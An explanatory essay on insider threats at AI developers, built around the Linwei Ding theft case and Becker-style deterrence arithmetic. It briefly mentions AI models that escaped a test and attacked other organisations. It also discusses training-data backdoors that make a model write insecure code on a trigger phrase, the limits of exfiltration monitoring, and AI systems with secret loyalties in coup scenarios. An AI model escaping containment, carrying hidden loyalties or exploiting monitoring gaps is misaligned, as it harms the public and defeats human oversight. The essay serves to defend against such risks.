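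It is much less clear whether the Act covers an authorised researcher who tampers with a model. Suppose she adds a few hundred examples to its training data so that the model writes insecure code whenever a prompt contains a particular phrase. No server crashes, and the model passes its usual tests. The Act defines damage to include impairing the "integrity" of data or a program, which could cover this, and the cost of retraining would easily exceed the Act's $5,000 threshold for serious cases.

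But changing the training data is her job. She could also plausibly say she was running an experiment, because safety researchers deliberately build models with backdoors to study them. No American court appears to have decided a case like this. The Beijing engineer who received five years and ten months had deleted files, which is much more obvious damage, and a Chinese court convicted him.

### How Linwei Ding took Google's secrets

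Linwei Ding founded a start-up in China while still working as an engineer at Google. His case is the best public example of how an insider theft at a major AI company proceeds from the first copied file to a prison sentence.

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. He uploaded confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). He copied text from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

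He took more than 1,000 files this way. They covered the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems for connecting them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The secrets in the indictment covered how to build and run the machines that train AI models, and didn't include any model's weights.

Reported page counts vary widely. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* refers to more than 2,000 pages containing AI trade secrets, while Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. The smaller figure may leave out confidential pages that weren't part of the charges.

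About three weeks after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed Ding about becoming its chief technology officer. The job paid about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent nearly five months in China from October 2022 and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing AI supercomputers. He did not tell Google about either company.

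In November 2023 he sent colleagues at Zhisuan a document that described their task as to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

### How Google found out

Google logged employees' file transfers, limited access to its most sensitive documents, and used software and human analysts to look for suspicious patterns in badge and login records. Ding still uploaded files for nearly a year before anyone stopped him.

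On 2 December 2023, while in China, he uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator on 8 December that he had only wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave. He also signed a statement that he had deleted all the confidential material he held. He didn't mention the earlier files, and later that month he downloaded them to his personal computer.

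Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing on 14 December and resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of Zhisuan. It suspended his access, searched his older network records and found the uploads. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China.

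Just over 19 months had passed since the first upload. Google already had the records it needed to discover the theft, but it didn't find the uploads in them until it had another reason to suspect him.

### From 175 years to one

In January 2026, a jury took three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to Bloomberg Government. The maximum sentences added up to 175 years.

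That August the judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted Ding of economic espionage because he didn't think Ding's later plans could prove his intent at the time of the theft. Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from the autumn of 2023. In the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria also found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

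On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution, about 13 months of the salary Rongshu offered him. *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives his fine as $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500.

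Judges sometimes sentence a non-citizen convicted of theft to one day less than a year, because a sentence of a year or more can make deportation almost certain. It is unclear whether that influenced Ding's sentence.

The seven remaining counts carried a combined maximum of 70 years, but that total exaggerates the risk he faced, since judges usually let prison terms for related crimes run at the same time. His sentence was about a tenth of the 10-year maximum for a single count.

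The sentence may be so short partly because federal sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on financial loss. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had lost nothing and that the guidelines recommended zero to six months, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). They asked for three months of home confinement. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the secrets to anyone, according to The Wire China. In his August ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

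It is fair to punish someone less if they didn't use what they stole. But when the sentence depends on the owner's loss, a thief may also get a lighter sentence because the company caught them early, before the theft did any damage. The owner's loss could also be much smaller than the harm to the public if someone stole a dangerous model.

Ding is appealing his conviction. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions covered five entities, according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

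The case may not be typical. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that in April 2025 Chhabria said he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a country other than China.

### What other insiders received

Other sentences for trade-secret theft have also been far below the maximum. Chenguang Gong received 46 months for taking more than 3,600 files from a California company, including files on technology for detecting nuclear missile launches, according to the US Department of Justice. Xiaolang Zhang received 120 days for stealing a document from Apple's self-driving car project.

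| Insider | Convicted of | Maximum per count | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaolang Zhang, Apple | Trade-secret theft | 10 years | 120 days |
| Linwei Ding, Google | Trade-secret theft | 10 years | 12 months minus a day |
| Anthony Levandowski, Google | Trade-secret theft | 10 years | 18 months, pardoned |
| Chenguang Gong, California company | Trade-secret theft | 10 years | 46 months |
| Davis Lu, Ohio company | Damaging computers | 10 years | 4 years |
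| Jinchao Wei, US Navy | Espionage | Life | 16 years 8 months |

These are well-known cases rather than a representative sample, and some defendants pleaded guilty, which normally reduces a sentence. An Israeli citizen who admitted conspiring to steal semiconductor designs in Arizona was sentenced only to time already served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

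Selling military secrets can bring a much longer sentence. Wei, a sailor, sold defence information to a Chinese intelligence officer for $12,000, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to More Than 16 Years*. His sentence was nearly 17 times as long as Ding's. A frontier model might be worth more to a foreign military than anything on Wei's ship, but a developer's weights are normally commercial property rather than classified information, so prosecutors would usually have to rely on trade-secret law.

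### Is it better to raise the penalty or the chance of getting caught?

If Congress responded to cases like Ding's by raising the maximum sentence, it might not help much. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of research on crime and punishment, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found much stronger evidence that a high chance of getting caught deters people than that a longer sentence does, especially when the sentence is already long.

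For example, a 5 per cent chance of ten years in prison and a 50 per cent chance of one year both average six months. Nagin's findings suggest that the 50 per cent chance would deter more people. The later years of a long sentence are easy to discount because they are so far off, and a 50 per cent chance of arrest is hard to ignore.

Severity still has some effect. A study of California's "three strikes" law that Nagin discusses found fewer arrests among people who faced a very long sentence for their next serious crime. Much of his evidence comes from street crime and policing, and an engineer who copies files for a year has far more time to think about the penalty than someone who steals a car.

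Some evidence from workplaces comes from Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee (2015), who studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell, mostly because existing employees changed their behavior rather than because managers replaced them. The restaurants installed the software at different times, which helped the researchers separate its effect from other changes.

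But in a study closer to office work, expecting a severe penalty deterred people more than expecting to get caught. John D'Arcy, Anat Hovav and Dennis Galletta (2009) surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies about whether they would misuse the company's systems in various situations. Richard Hollinger and John Clark (1983), who surveyed more than 9,000 employees, linked both expecting to get caught and expecting a severe penalty to lower theft.

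Surveys are weaker evidence because people may not do what they say they would. The restaurant thefts were small, and none of this research measured what would stop somebody from stealing an AI model. The practical case for making punishment more certain is stronger than the scientific one, because an AI developer can't change the criminal law but can make theft much easier to detect.

### Would an AI developer notice?

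Five people familiar with the matter said OpenAI employees had been warning managers about weak security since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from November. Some staff took their concerns to the board and concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

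Their main complaint was that too many people could see too much information. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could read about sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. A thief once needed a long time to find anything useful in such a large repository, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. Prosecutors in the recording-device case allege that the engineer used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

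Wide access makes theft easier and detection harder. If 2,000 people can open a file and hundreds of them do so each week, a security team can learn almost nothing from one more opening. An unexpected copy is much easier to investigate when only ten people can open the file.

OpenAI told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its main repository doesn't contain model weights. It also said it invests heavily in protecting against insiders. The complaints cover several years, so some of the problems may be old.

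Managers also put speed first in a more recent case. Two employees warned OpenAI's executives about security months before the company's models escaped a test and attacked other organisations, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The warning was about containing AI models rather than watching staff, but the same release dates put pressure on both kinds of security.

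In August 2026, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. Earlier, while the company was developing its o1 model, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared offices. Dataconomy's *OpenAI thinks its being watched* (2025) describes this policy, known as "information tenting". Futurism reports that the company also installed fingerprint scanners.

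OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring people to look for insider threats. OpenAI was advertising for an insider-risk investigator by 2024, and in August 2025 it made a former FBI agent with nearly 24 years' experience its head of corporate security. Anthropic says it monitors for insider threats, and according to Constantin, it has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff.

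Hiring shows that the companies take the problem seriously, but not how many thefts they would catch. The chance of getting caught probably depends on what the insider takes. A large model's weights can fill a terabyte, which would take about 28 hours to copy at 10 megabytes per second. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it limits how quickly data can leave the systems that hold its weights, which gives its security team more time to notice a theft.

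Monitoring is much less likely to catch theft of research knowledge. Ding's PDFs were tiny by comparison, and an employee can photograph a screen or remember an experiment's result without moving any file.

The time it takes to discover a theft also varies a lot. xAI says it noticed its former engineer's alleged copying after 17 days, while Google took more than 19 months to find Ding's first uploads. Both discoveries came after the employee had resigned.

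A developer could measure its chances of catching an insider by asking a few trusted employees to try to copy harmless decoy files, without telling the security team, and recording how many get caught and how quickly. If the results were good, it could share them with the rest of the staff, since monitoring only deters people who know about it. Staff don't need to know exactly how the monitoring works.

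### Will the company call the police?

Insiders who are caught aren't always prosecuted. In surveys that CERT helped to run in the 2010s, American organisations said they handled about three-quarters of insider incidents internally, without the police or legal action. Common reasons were that the damage was too small or the evidence too weak. Many of those incidents were probably minor, so the share handled internally may be lower for thefts of AI models.

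An AI developer has other reasons to keep quiet. A trial would reveal its poor security to customers and investors, and defence lawyers would want to examine the stolen secrets, though a judge can restrict who sees them. After an outsider broke into an OpenAI staff forum in 2023, the company told its employees and board but not the public or the FBI, according to Digital Trends. The company said that no customer or partner data had been stolen and that it didn't consider the attack a threat to national security.

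Companies may be more willing to involve the authorities now that governments treat AI as a strategic asset. Google cooperated in the Ding case, and xAI and Apple have sued over alleged thefts. Even when a company cooperates, prosecutors need a defendant they can arrest.

The United States has no extradition treaty with China or Saudi Arabia. In June 2018, federal agents searched the California home of a former Apple engineer suspected of stealing self-driving car technology. He flew to China that night. Prosecutors later charged him, but he hasn't stood trial. Ten days after the search, agents arrested Zhang, who worked on the same Apple project, at San Jose airport as he tried to leave for China.

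Someone who escapes can still be arrested when they travel. Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, the Chinese intelligence officer who tried to steal aircraft engine technology, and sent him to the United States for trial. The United States can also sanction a thief's business partners abroad, cutting them off from American banks and customers.

Punishing the organisation that wanted the secret is even harder. Walter Liew, a California businessman, initially received 15 years in prison for selling DuPont's method of making a white pigment to companies controlled by the Chinese state, including Pangang Group. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its 15-year-old case against Pangang, and it can't bring the same charges again, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

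A developer that catches an employee copying files can lose a lot by waiting. It should immediately cut off the employee's access and preserve the evidence, then search their older records before accepting an innocent explanation. Google's investigator interviewed Ding 30 days before he was due to fly to Beijing, and the FBI searched his home the day before the flight.

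## Does deterrence hold when the prize is transformative?

The threat of punishment deters a self-interested person only if what they risk outweighs what they hope to gain. The risk may no longer outweigh the gain when the prize is a transformative asset, meaning one whose possession could shift wealth or power on the scale of states, such as a very capable AI model.

### Becker's model of crime

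Economists usually start from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. Becker assumed that a person commits a crime if they expect it to leave them better off than spending the same time and effort on something else. On this view, criminals differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose, not necessarily in their motives.

A simplified version applies to an insider at an AI developer. Let G be the value the insider places on success, S what they lose if they fail, and p the chance that somebody stops them before they benefit. A purely self-interested insider acts if (1 − p)G exceeds pS.

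Suppose an insider who is caught loses S, worth $20 million in shares, future pay and the misery of prison. If the probability of being caught, p, is 0.5, the prize has to be worth more than $20 million to outweigh the risk. If p is 0.9, it has to be worth more than $180 million, because the insider is nine times as likely to lose as to win.

In Becker's own formula, a convicted offender receives the penalty but keeps the gain. This fits an insider whose buyer already has the files when the police arrive. The insider acts if the gain G is greater than pS, the probability of conviction times the penalty. Keeping the gain after conviction makes a large difference when p is high.

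| Chance of failure or arrest | Prize needed if security stops the theft | Prize needed if the arrest comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20 million | $10 million |
| 90% | $180 million | $18 million |
| 99% | $1.98 billion | $19.8 million |

However good the police are, if they make arrests only after the theft, the insider never needs a prize above $20 million to make it worthwhile, because that is everything the insider has to lose. Stopping thefts in progress can raise the required prize without limit.

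The same arithmetic is a reason to care more about certainty than severity. Starting from a 90 per cent chance of stopping the insider, a penalty 10 per cent heavier raises the required prize to $198 million, while a 10 per cent increase in p, to 0.99, raises it to $1.98 billion. Even an insider indifferent to risk responds more to certainty here, because a higher p also makes them less likely to get the prize, whereas Becker thought that only offenders who enjoy risk respond more to certainty than to severity.

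These figures apply only to someone who values every dollar equally, and few people do. An insider with $25 million might instead care about proportional changes in their wealth and expect to have $5 million left after a failed theft. To break even, they would need a prize of $100 million at p = 0.5 and about $49 trillion at p = 0.9, which is more than the US economy produces in a year. (The second prize solves 0.1 ln(1 + G/25) = 0.9 ln 5, with G in millions of dollars.) In this model, good security makes a cautious rich person almost impossible to bribe.

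But insiders act on their own estimate of p, and many of the spies Wilder studied were overconfident. If this cautious employee wrongly believes the chance of failure is 10 per cent, about $5 million would be enough.

### Nobody can lose more than they have

Becker's model also implies that if offenders are indifferent to risk, a government can save money on enforcement by catching very few of them and punishing those few enormously. A 1 per cent chance of losing $2 billion should deter such offenders as well as the certainty of losing $20 million. But hardly any employees of an AI developer have $2 billion to lose, so the developer probably can't make up for weak monitoring with larger penalties.

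The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because a court can't collect the rest. Shavell was writing about accidents, such as a meltdown at a nuclear plant whose owner has far too little money to cover the damage, but the same limit on what a court can collect applies to deliberate theft. A researcher with $10 million who gives away a model faces the same financial loss whether the harm is $10 million or $10 billion.

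Prison is the obvious supplement to fines. In *Criminal Law and the Optimal use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (1985), Shavell noted that the fine needed to deter someone may exceed everything they own, in which case no fine will work. Becker adds that a given sentence costs high earners more, since they give up more income. At OpenAI's average stock pay for 2025, a year in prison means losing $1.5 million in shares as well as one's freedom.

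But prison terms are also capped. If an employee would pay $5 million to avoid each year in prison, the ten-year maximum for one count of trade-secret theft adds $50 million to S, whether the stolen model is worth $100 million or $100 billion. Some technology company insiders have received sentences of less than a year.

Shavell also suggests making other parties liable if they have assets and some control over the person who might do harm. This could work well against a rival company that hires a thief, since the company has far more to lose than the thief and a court can take money from its bank accounts. Such liability would do little against a foreign intelligence service.

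### How the sum changes with the motive

Someone who wants money will compare S with the bribe, and a buyer can raise the bribe as the asset becomes more valuable, while S stays the same. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion to a foreign government, which offers an engineer $200 million on delivery. That exceeds the $180 million needed to outweigh S at p = 0.9. Because nine attempts in ten fail, the government expects to pay only $20 million on average for a one in ten chance of getting the model.

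A buyer can also promise to cover the insider's losses. Shavell found that liability insurance can make people less careful if the insurer can't observe how careful they are. A buyer who wants the theft to happen needs the insider to be careful only about getting caught. If the buyer covers $18 million of the $20 million at risk, the cautious employee who wanted $49 trillion at p = 0.9 would now accept about $28 million. Reimbursement is therefore a much cheaper way to tempt a rich person than a bigger bribe.

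The employee would have to trust a promise of reimbursement that no court would enforce. No one can give back time spent in prison, though a state can sometimes shorten it. Xu Yanjun, the Chinese intelligence officer sentenced to 20 years for trying to steal aircraft engine technology, went home in a prisoner exchange in November 2024 after less than seven years in custody. The Saudi consulate offered to pay the former OpenAI engineer's bail, but that wasn't reimbursement, because bail is not a penalty and, The Jerusalem Post reported, the judge who released him cited insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government.

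Becker counts an offender's income as "monetary plus psychic", so the model also covers people like Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who wanted an outcome rather than money. Suppose an employee believes that a leak would save 8,000 lives on average. US government agencies value a life at about $13 million when they assess safety rules, which would make G roughly $104 billion. With S at $20 million, the chance of stopping this employee would have to exceed 99.98 per cent to deter them. Even if they valued a stranger's life at a thousandth of the government's figure, it would have to exceed 84 per cent.

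Few people are that consistent, and a thoughtful believer should also count the deaths a leak might cause. But another five years on the sentence won't do much to deter a believer who has counted them and still thinks the leak is right. A high chance of failure might, because a leak that security blocks saves nobody, and the same information might do more good if given to a regulator.

A coerced employee faces a different choice because she also stands to lose something by refusing. Call the threatened harm to her family H. If the handler would carry out the threat after either a refusal or a failed attempt, she would give in under the same condition as before, with H in place of G. A shrewder handler would promise to spare her family in return for an honest attempt, even if it fails. She would then give in whenever H was greater than pS. At p = 0.9 and S = $20 million, she would give in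 if she considered the harm worse than losing $18 million. Without the promise, she would have to consider it worse than losing $180 million.

Most people would say a parent's life is worth more to them than either figure, so neither a long sentence nor good security is likely to outweigh a believable threat to kill that parent. A heavier penalty could even help the handler, who can use it to frighten an insider once she has done him one favour. She is more likely to refuse if reporting the threat to the company's security team would make her family safer.

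Someone with a grievance may barely consider the penalty, because revenge is immediate and punishment can take years. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, was sentenced more than four years after he first uploaded Google's files. If an angry employee gives such a distant loss a tenth of its proper weight, $20 million counts as $2 million, and a prize worth $2 million to them is enough at p = 0.5. An employee who has already resigned or knows they will be fired also has less to lose, because they will lose the job and the unvested shares anyway. Anger fades, so a rule that makes people wait a day for approval could prevent some sabotage that no prison term would.

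### When success removes the punishment

The calculation so far assumes that an insider who fails is punished and one who succeeds is not. In practice, an insider who succeeds may still go to prison later, with probability r. The prize then has to exceed pS/(1 − p) + rS.

At a company with poor security, nearly all the deterrence comes from the chance of being caught later. If the company stops only 10 per cent of thefts in progress but the authorities later catch 80 per cent of successful thieves, an insider with $20 million to lose needs a prize worth about $18.2 million for the theft to be worthwhile. Without the later arrests, a prize of about $2.2 million would be enough.

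A transformative asset might remove the risk of punishment for an insider who succeeds. A sponsor that wins a decisive military or economic lead could protect its source from any foreign court, and an insider who personally gained enough power could choose the prosecutors. The penalty would still matter if the attempt failed.

Coup attempts show that many people will risk severe penalties for about an even chance of power. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. Plotters who fail commonly face long imprisonment or execution. The count doesn't include plots that fear prevented, so it can't show that severe penalties are useless.

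A coup plotter traditionally needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse or inform on the plot. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of soldiers and officials. They worry about a leader who openly builds AI systems loyal to himself, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group that keeps the most powerful capabilities for its own use. Heads of state, military commanders and executives of AI companies are best placed to attempt such a coup.

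Nobody has carried out a coup like this, and stealing a model would be far from enough. The thief would also need enormous computing power and a way to turn the model's abilities into control over armed forces or institutions before anyone else reacted. Rival developers would probably have similar models within months. The danger is greater if one developer moves well ahead of the others, or if the government and the army already depend on a model that someone has corrupted.

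### Executives as insiders

A company can dismiss an engineer much more easily than it can dismiss the person who runs it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. An outside law firm later concluded that his conduct hadn't required his removal. The dispute wasn't about theft or sabotage, but a board trying to remove an executive who had tampered with a model could meet the same resistance, especially if it couldn't reveal its evidence. At Meta, the founder controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so the board couldn't remove him against his will for long.

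*AI Integrity* ranks the groups that might secretly tamper with a frontier model. It puts foreign states first, since they have the money, the skills and a record of sabotaging other countries' technology. Insiders and terrorist groups come next as moderately likely, with terrorists less likely to succeed. The ranking is a judgement rather than a count of attacks, and the groups overlap because a state can recruit an insider. In that case, the state gets most of the benefit while the employee faces prison. The state risks retaliation and diplomatic damage only if someone can prove it was responsible.

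*AI Integrity* singles out executives because ordinary controls restrain them less. They can often override a security rule, describe unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review that follows. In Becker's terms this lowers p, which makes an executive's wealth a weaker deterrent. Suppose an executive would lose $5 billion if he were stopped while tampering. If the chance of being stopped is 90 per cent, success would have to be worth more than $45 billion to him to justify the risk. If his authority cuts that chance to 10 per cent, the threshold falls to about $560 million.

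An executive would also gain something different. He already has more money than he can spend, and he can probably get richer by running the company honestly, so the temptation would be power. He might even see taking it as a duty, if he had persuaded himself that he would use a very capable model more wisely than a government or a competitor would. Davidson and his co-authors are especially concerned about AI systems with secret loyalties, because a system that helps to train its successor could pass its loyalty on.

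*AI Integrity* cites Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as historical precedents. They are good evidence that senior people can deceive regulators and their own staff for years, even when they risk prison. But courts eventually sentenced the founder of Theranos to more than 11 years in prison and Enron's former chief executive to 24, later cut to 14. Neither had a product that could have protected them from the police, so their cases are a poor guide to what would happen to an executive who had one.

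A corrupt executive who can't alter a training run himself has to ask a junior engineer, who may refuse or report him. As AI systems take over that engineer's work, the executive may no longer need the engineer's help.

### Why most thefts still wouldn't pay

Insiders rarely get close to the full value of what they steal. They can't advertise a stolen model, and a buyer who receives the files first has no obligation to pay. If an engineer could expect 1 per cent of a $10 billion model, the $100 million would be too little at p = 0.9 but more than enough at p = 0.5. Ding's salary at a young Chinese company was a tiny fraction of what Google's designs could have been worth to a competitor. This argument covers only insiders who want to be paid, so it doesn't apply to someone who steals out of ideological belief.

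Weights are also hard for an individual to use. Running a frontier model for many users takes a data centre, so a thief needs one of the few customers that already have one. Looking for a buyer creates evidence, and the buyer may be an undercover agent. The weights also lose value during the search. If newer models halve that value every six months, a thief who takes a year to find a buyer has a quarter of it left to sell. *AI Integrity* leaves criminal gangs off its list of likely saboteurs partly because tampering with a model would earn them less than stealing its weights. However, someone who wants to publish the weights needs neither a buyer nor a data centre.

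A recruit with marketable skills also has attractive legal alternatives. Becker expected crime to fall when people could earn more lawfully, and an AI researcher who can raise money for a start-up could become very rich without risking prison. A contractor may have the same access but no investors, which makes the legal alternatives less attractive.

Becker didn't think people decide whether to betray their colleagues by multiplying probabilities. He said his approach doesn't assume "lightning-fast calculation", and he included a person's willingness to break the law among the things that determine how often they do it. For most employees, conscience and friendship probably settle the question before they consider the penalty, so no realistic bribe would be enough.

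That is reassuring about a typical employee, but deterrence is for the few people whose conscience doesn't rule out theft, and a recruiter will be looking for them. Some people who don't weigh the consequences are also impulsive, and may ignore a penalty that would stop a more careful thief.

Better security is the most convincing answer to the problem of a huge prize. It raises the chance of catching insiders before they benefit, and it can help even against someone who has nothing to lose, because blocking a theft doesn't depend on the thief fearing punishment. It works less well for research secrets, which an employee can remember.

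Raising p costs money and annoys staff. Becker wanted society to spend on enforcement only until a further reduction in crime cost more than it was worth. That point comes quickly for office theft, but much more expensive precautions can be worth buying to protect a transformative asset. If the theft of a model would do $100 billion of harm, a control that cuts the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point prevents $1 billion of expected harm a year, and would be good value at $500 million. A developer that would bear only a small part of the harm might still refuse to pay for the control, which is an argument for regulation. Shavell recommends direct safety rules for people who can't pay for the damage they might do, provided the regulator knows enough to write good ones.

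### Where punishment works, and where limits have to do the job

The threat of prosecution and lawsuits should still deter many employees from selling files to a commercial rival, particularly if the developer reads its logs promptly. The employee usually wants to keep living and working in the same country, the buyer has assets a court can seize, and the secret is worth millions rather than a place in history.

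Deterrence is much less reliable against an employee backed by a state, a believer willing to go to prison, someone whose family is in danger, or an executive who expects to be beyond the law if he succeeds. The developer has to make sure none of these people can do the damage alone.

In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the plane, killing himself and 149 other people. No penalty could have deterred him. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out, and the stronger door also stopped the captain from getting back in. Within days of the crash, European regulators recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times, though they later let airlines decide.

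When AI developers divide research into sealed compartments, they make it harder for an insider to learn everything, but *AI Integrity* warns that they also concentrate power in the few people who understand the whole process. A small, secretive team is therefore well protected against ordinary thieves but not against its own leader.

Requiring two approvals is a simple limit. In the earlier example of 1,000 people with access, the chance that at least one of them turned within a year was about 9.5 per cent. The chance that two or more turn in the same year is only about 0.5 per cent, and those two would still have to find each other. The real improvement would be smaller, because an insider can recruit a colleague or trick an honest one into approving a plausible request, and people who approve 50 requests a day stop reading them.

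*AI Integrity* recommends such approvals before a developer changes a training dataset or deploys a new model, along with an independent check that the deployed model matches the approved version. Delaney and colleagues want developers to tell regulators, in confidence, how many people can access the weights, including those of retired models that are still highly capable. A forgotten copy of a retired model could be the easiest one to steal. They also suggest testing security against an insider assumed to have help from a foreign intelligence service, which is a sensible way to prepare for someone whom prison won't deter.

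The model can be part of the defence. Delaney and colleagues ask whether internal models refuse clearly harmful instructions even when an authorised employee gives them. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems not to help with a seizure of power, audit them for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several independent groups. Training a model to refuse would offer little protection if the chief executive could order a version without the refusals, so someone outside the chief executive's control has to know which versions exist and who uses them.

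All of these limits have to apply to the company's leaders too. If the chief executive can suspend the approval rule, or dismiss the person who keeps the logs before anyone else sees the logs, the limits mainly restrain people with less power to do harm. A board could test this by having the chief executive ask staff, without warning, for an urgent copy of a decoy weights file with no second approval. Staff should refuse, and someone other than the chief executive should report the request to the board.
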